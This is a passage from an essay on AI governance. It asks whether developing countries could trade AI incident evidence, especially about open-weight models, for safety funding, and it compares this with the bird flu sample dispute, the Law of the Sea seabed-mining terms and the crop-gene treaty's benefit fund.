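Indonesia could stop sending bird flu samples abroad because the virus was circulating there. In AI, the closest equivalent that developing countries could withhold is evidence of incidents, such as a scam in Kiswahili that a Kenyan agency notices first.

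That evidence is worth more when it concerns an open-weight model. When people use a hosted model, the developer keeps logs and can often find the misuse without Kenya's help. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company has the logs, and the local police or incident team may be the only ones who know about the misuse. Open models thus give recipients more to bargain with and providers less. The effect is probably modest. A company needs a virus sample to make a product, whereas an incident report is only useful information, and its value falls once one country has shared it. Withholding a report would also hurt the country's own citizens, who would wait longer for a fix.

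Some developing countries do have inputs to AI, such as minerals, cheap electricity, land for data centres and large numbers of users. Providers already buy these on ordinary commercial terms. A country could in theory add safety funding to the price, but it would be dealing with mining or cloud companies, which have no particular interest in funding an incident team.

### The treaties nobody cites

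These cases are all famous, the nuclear and ozone treaties because they more or less worked. Anyone who studies only these cases will overestimate how often such bargains succeed. Two less famous bargains had different outcomes.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Companies that mined them would have had to make their technology available, on fair commercial terms, to an international mining enterprise and to developing countries. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. In 1994 governments negotiated a second agreement that removed the duty to transfer technology, and most rich countries then joined, though the United States still has not. By 2024, the International Seabed Authority had no mining revenue to share.

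A 2001 treaty on crop genes is closer to the pandemic annex. Countries pool seeds from their gene banks. A company owes a small percentage of its sales to a fund for farmers in developing countries if it sells a variety bred from those seeds and stops others from using it for research. The first such payment, about $119,000, came in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Part of the delay is because plant breeding is slow. But breeders could also take seeds from other collections and owe nothing, a loophole the Africa Group is trying to close for pathogens.

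Offers that one side declined before anyone drafted a treaty leave even less of a record. Nobody keeps a list of them, so the share of benefit-for-restraint bargains that fail is unknown, but it is almost certainly higher than these cases suggest.
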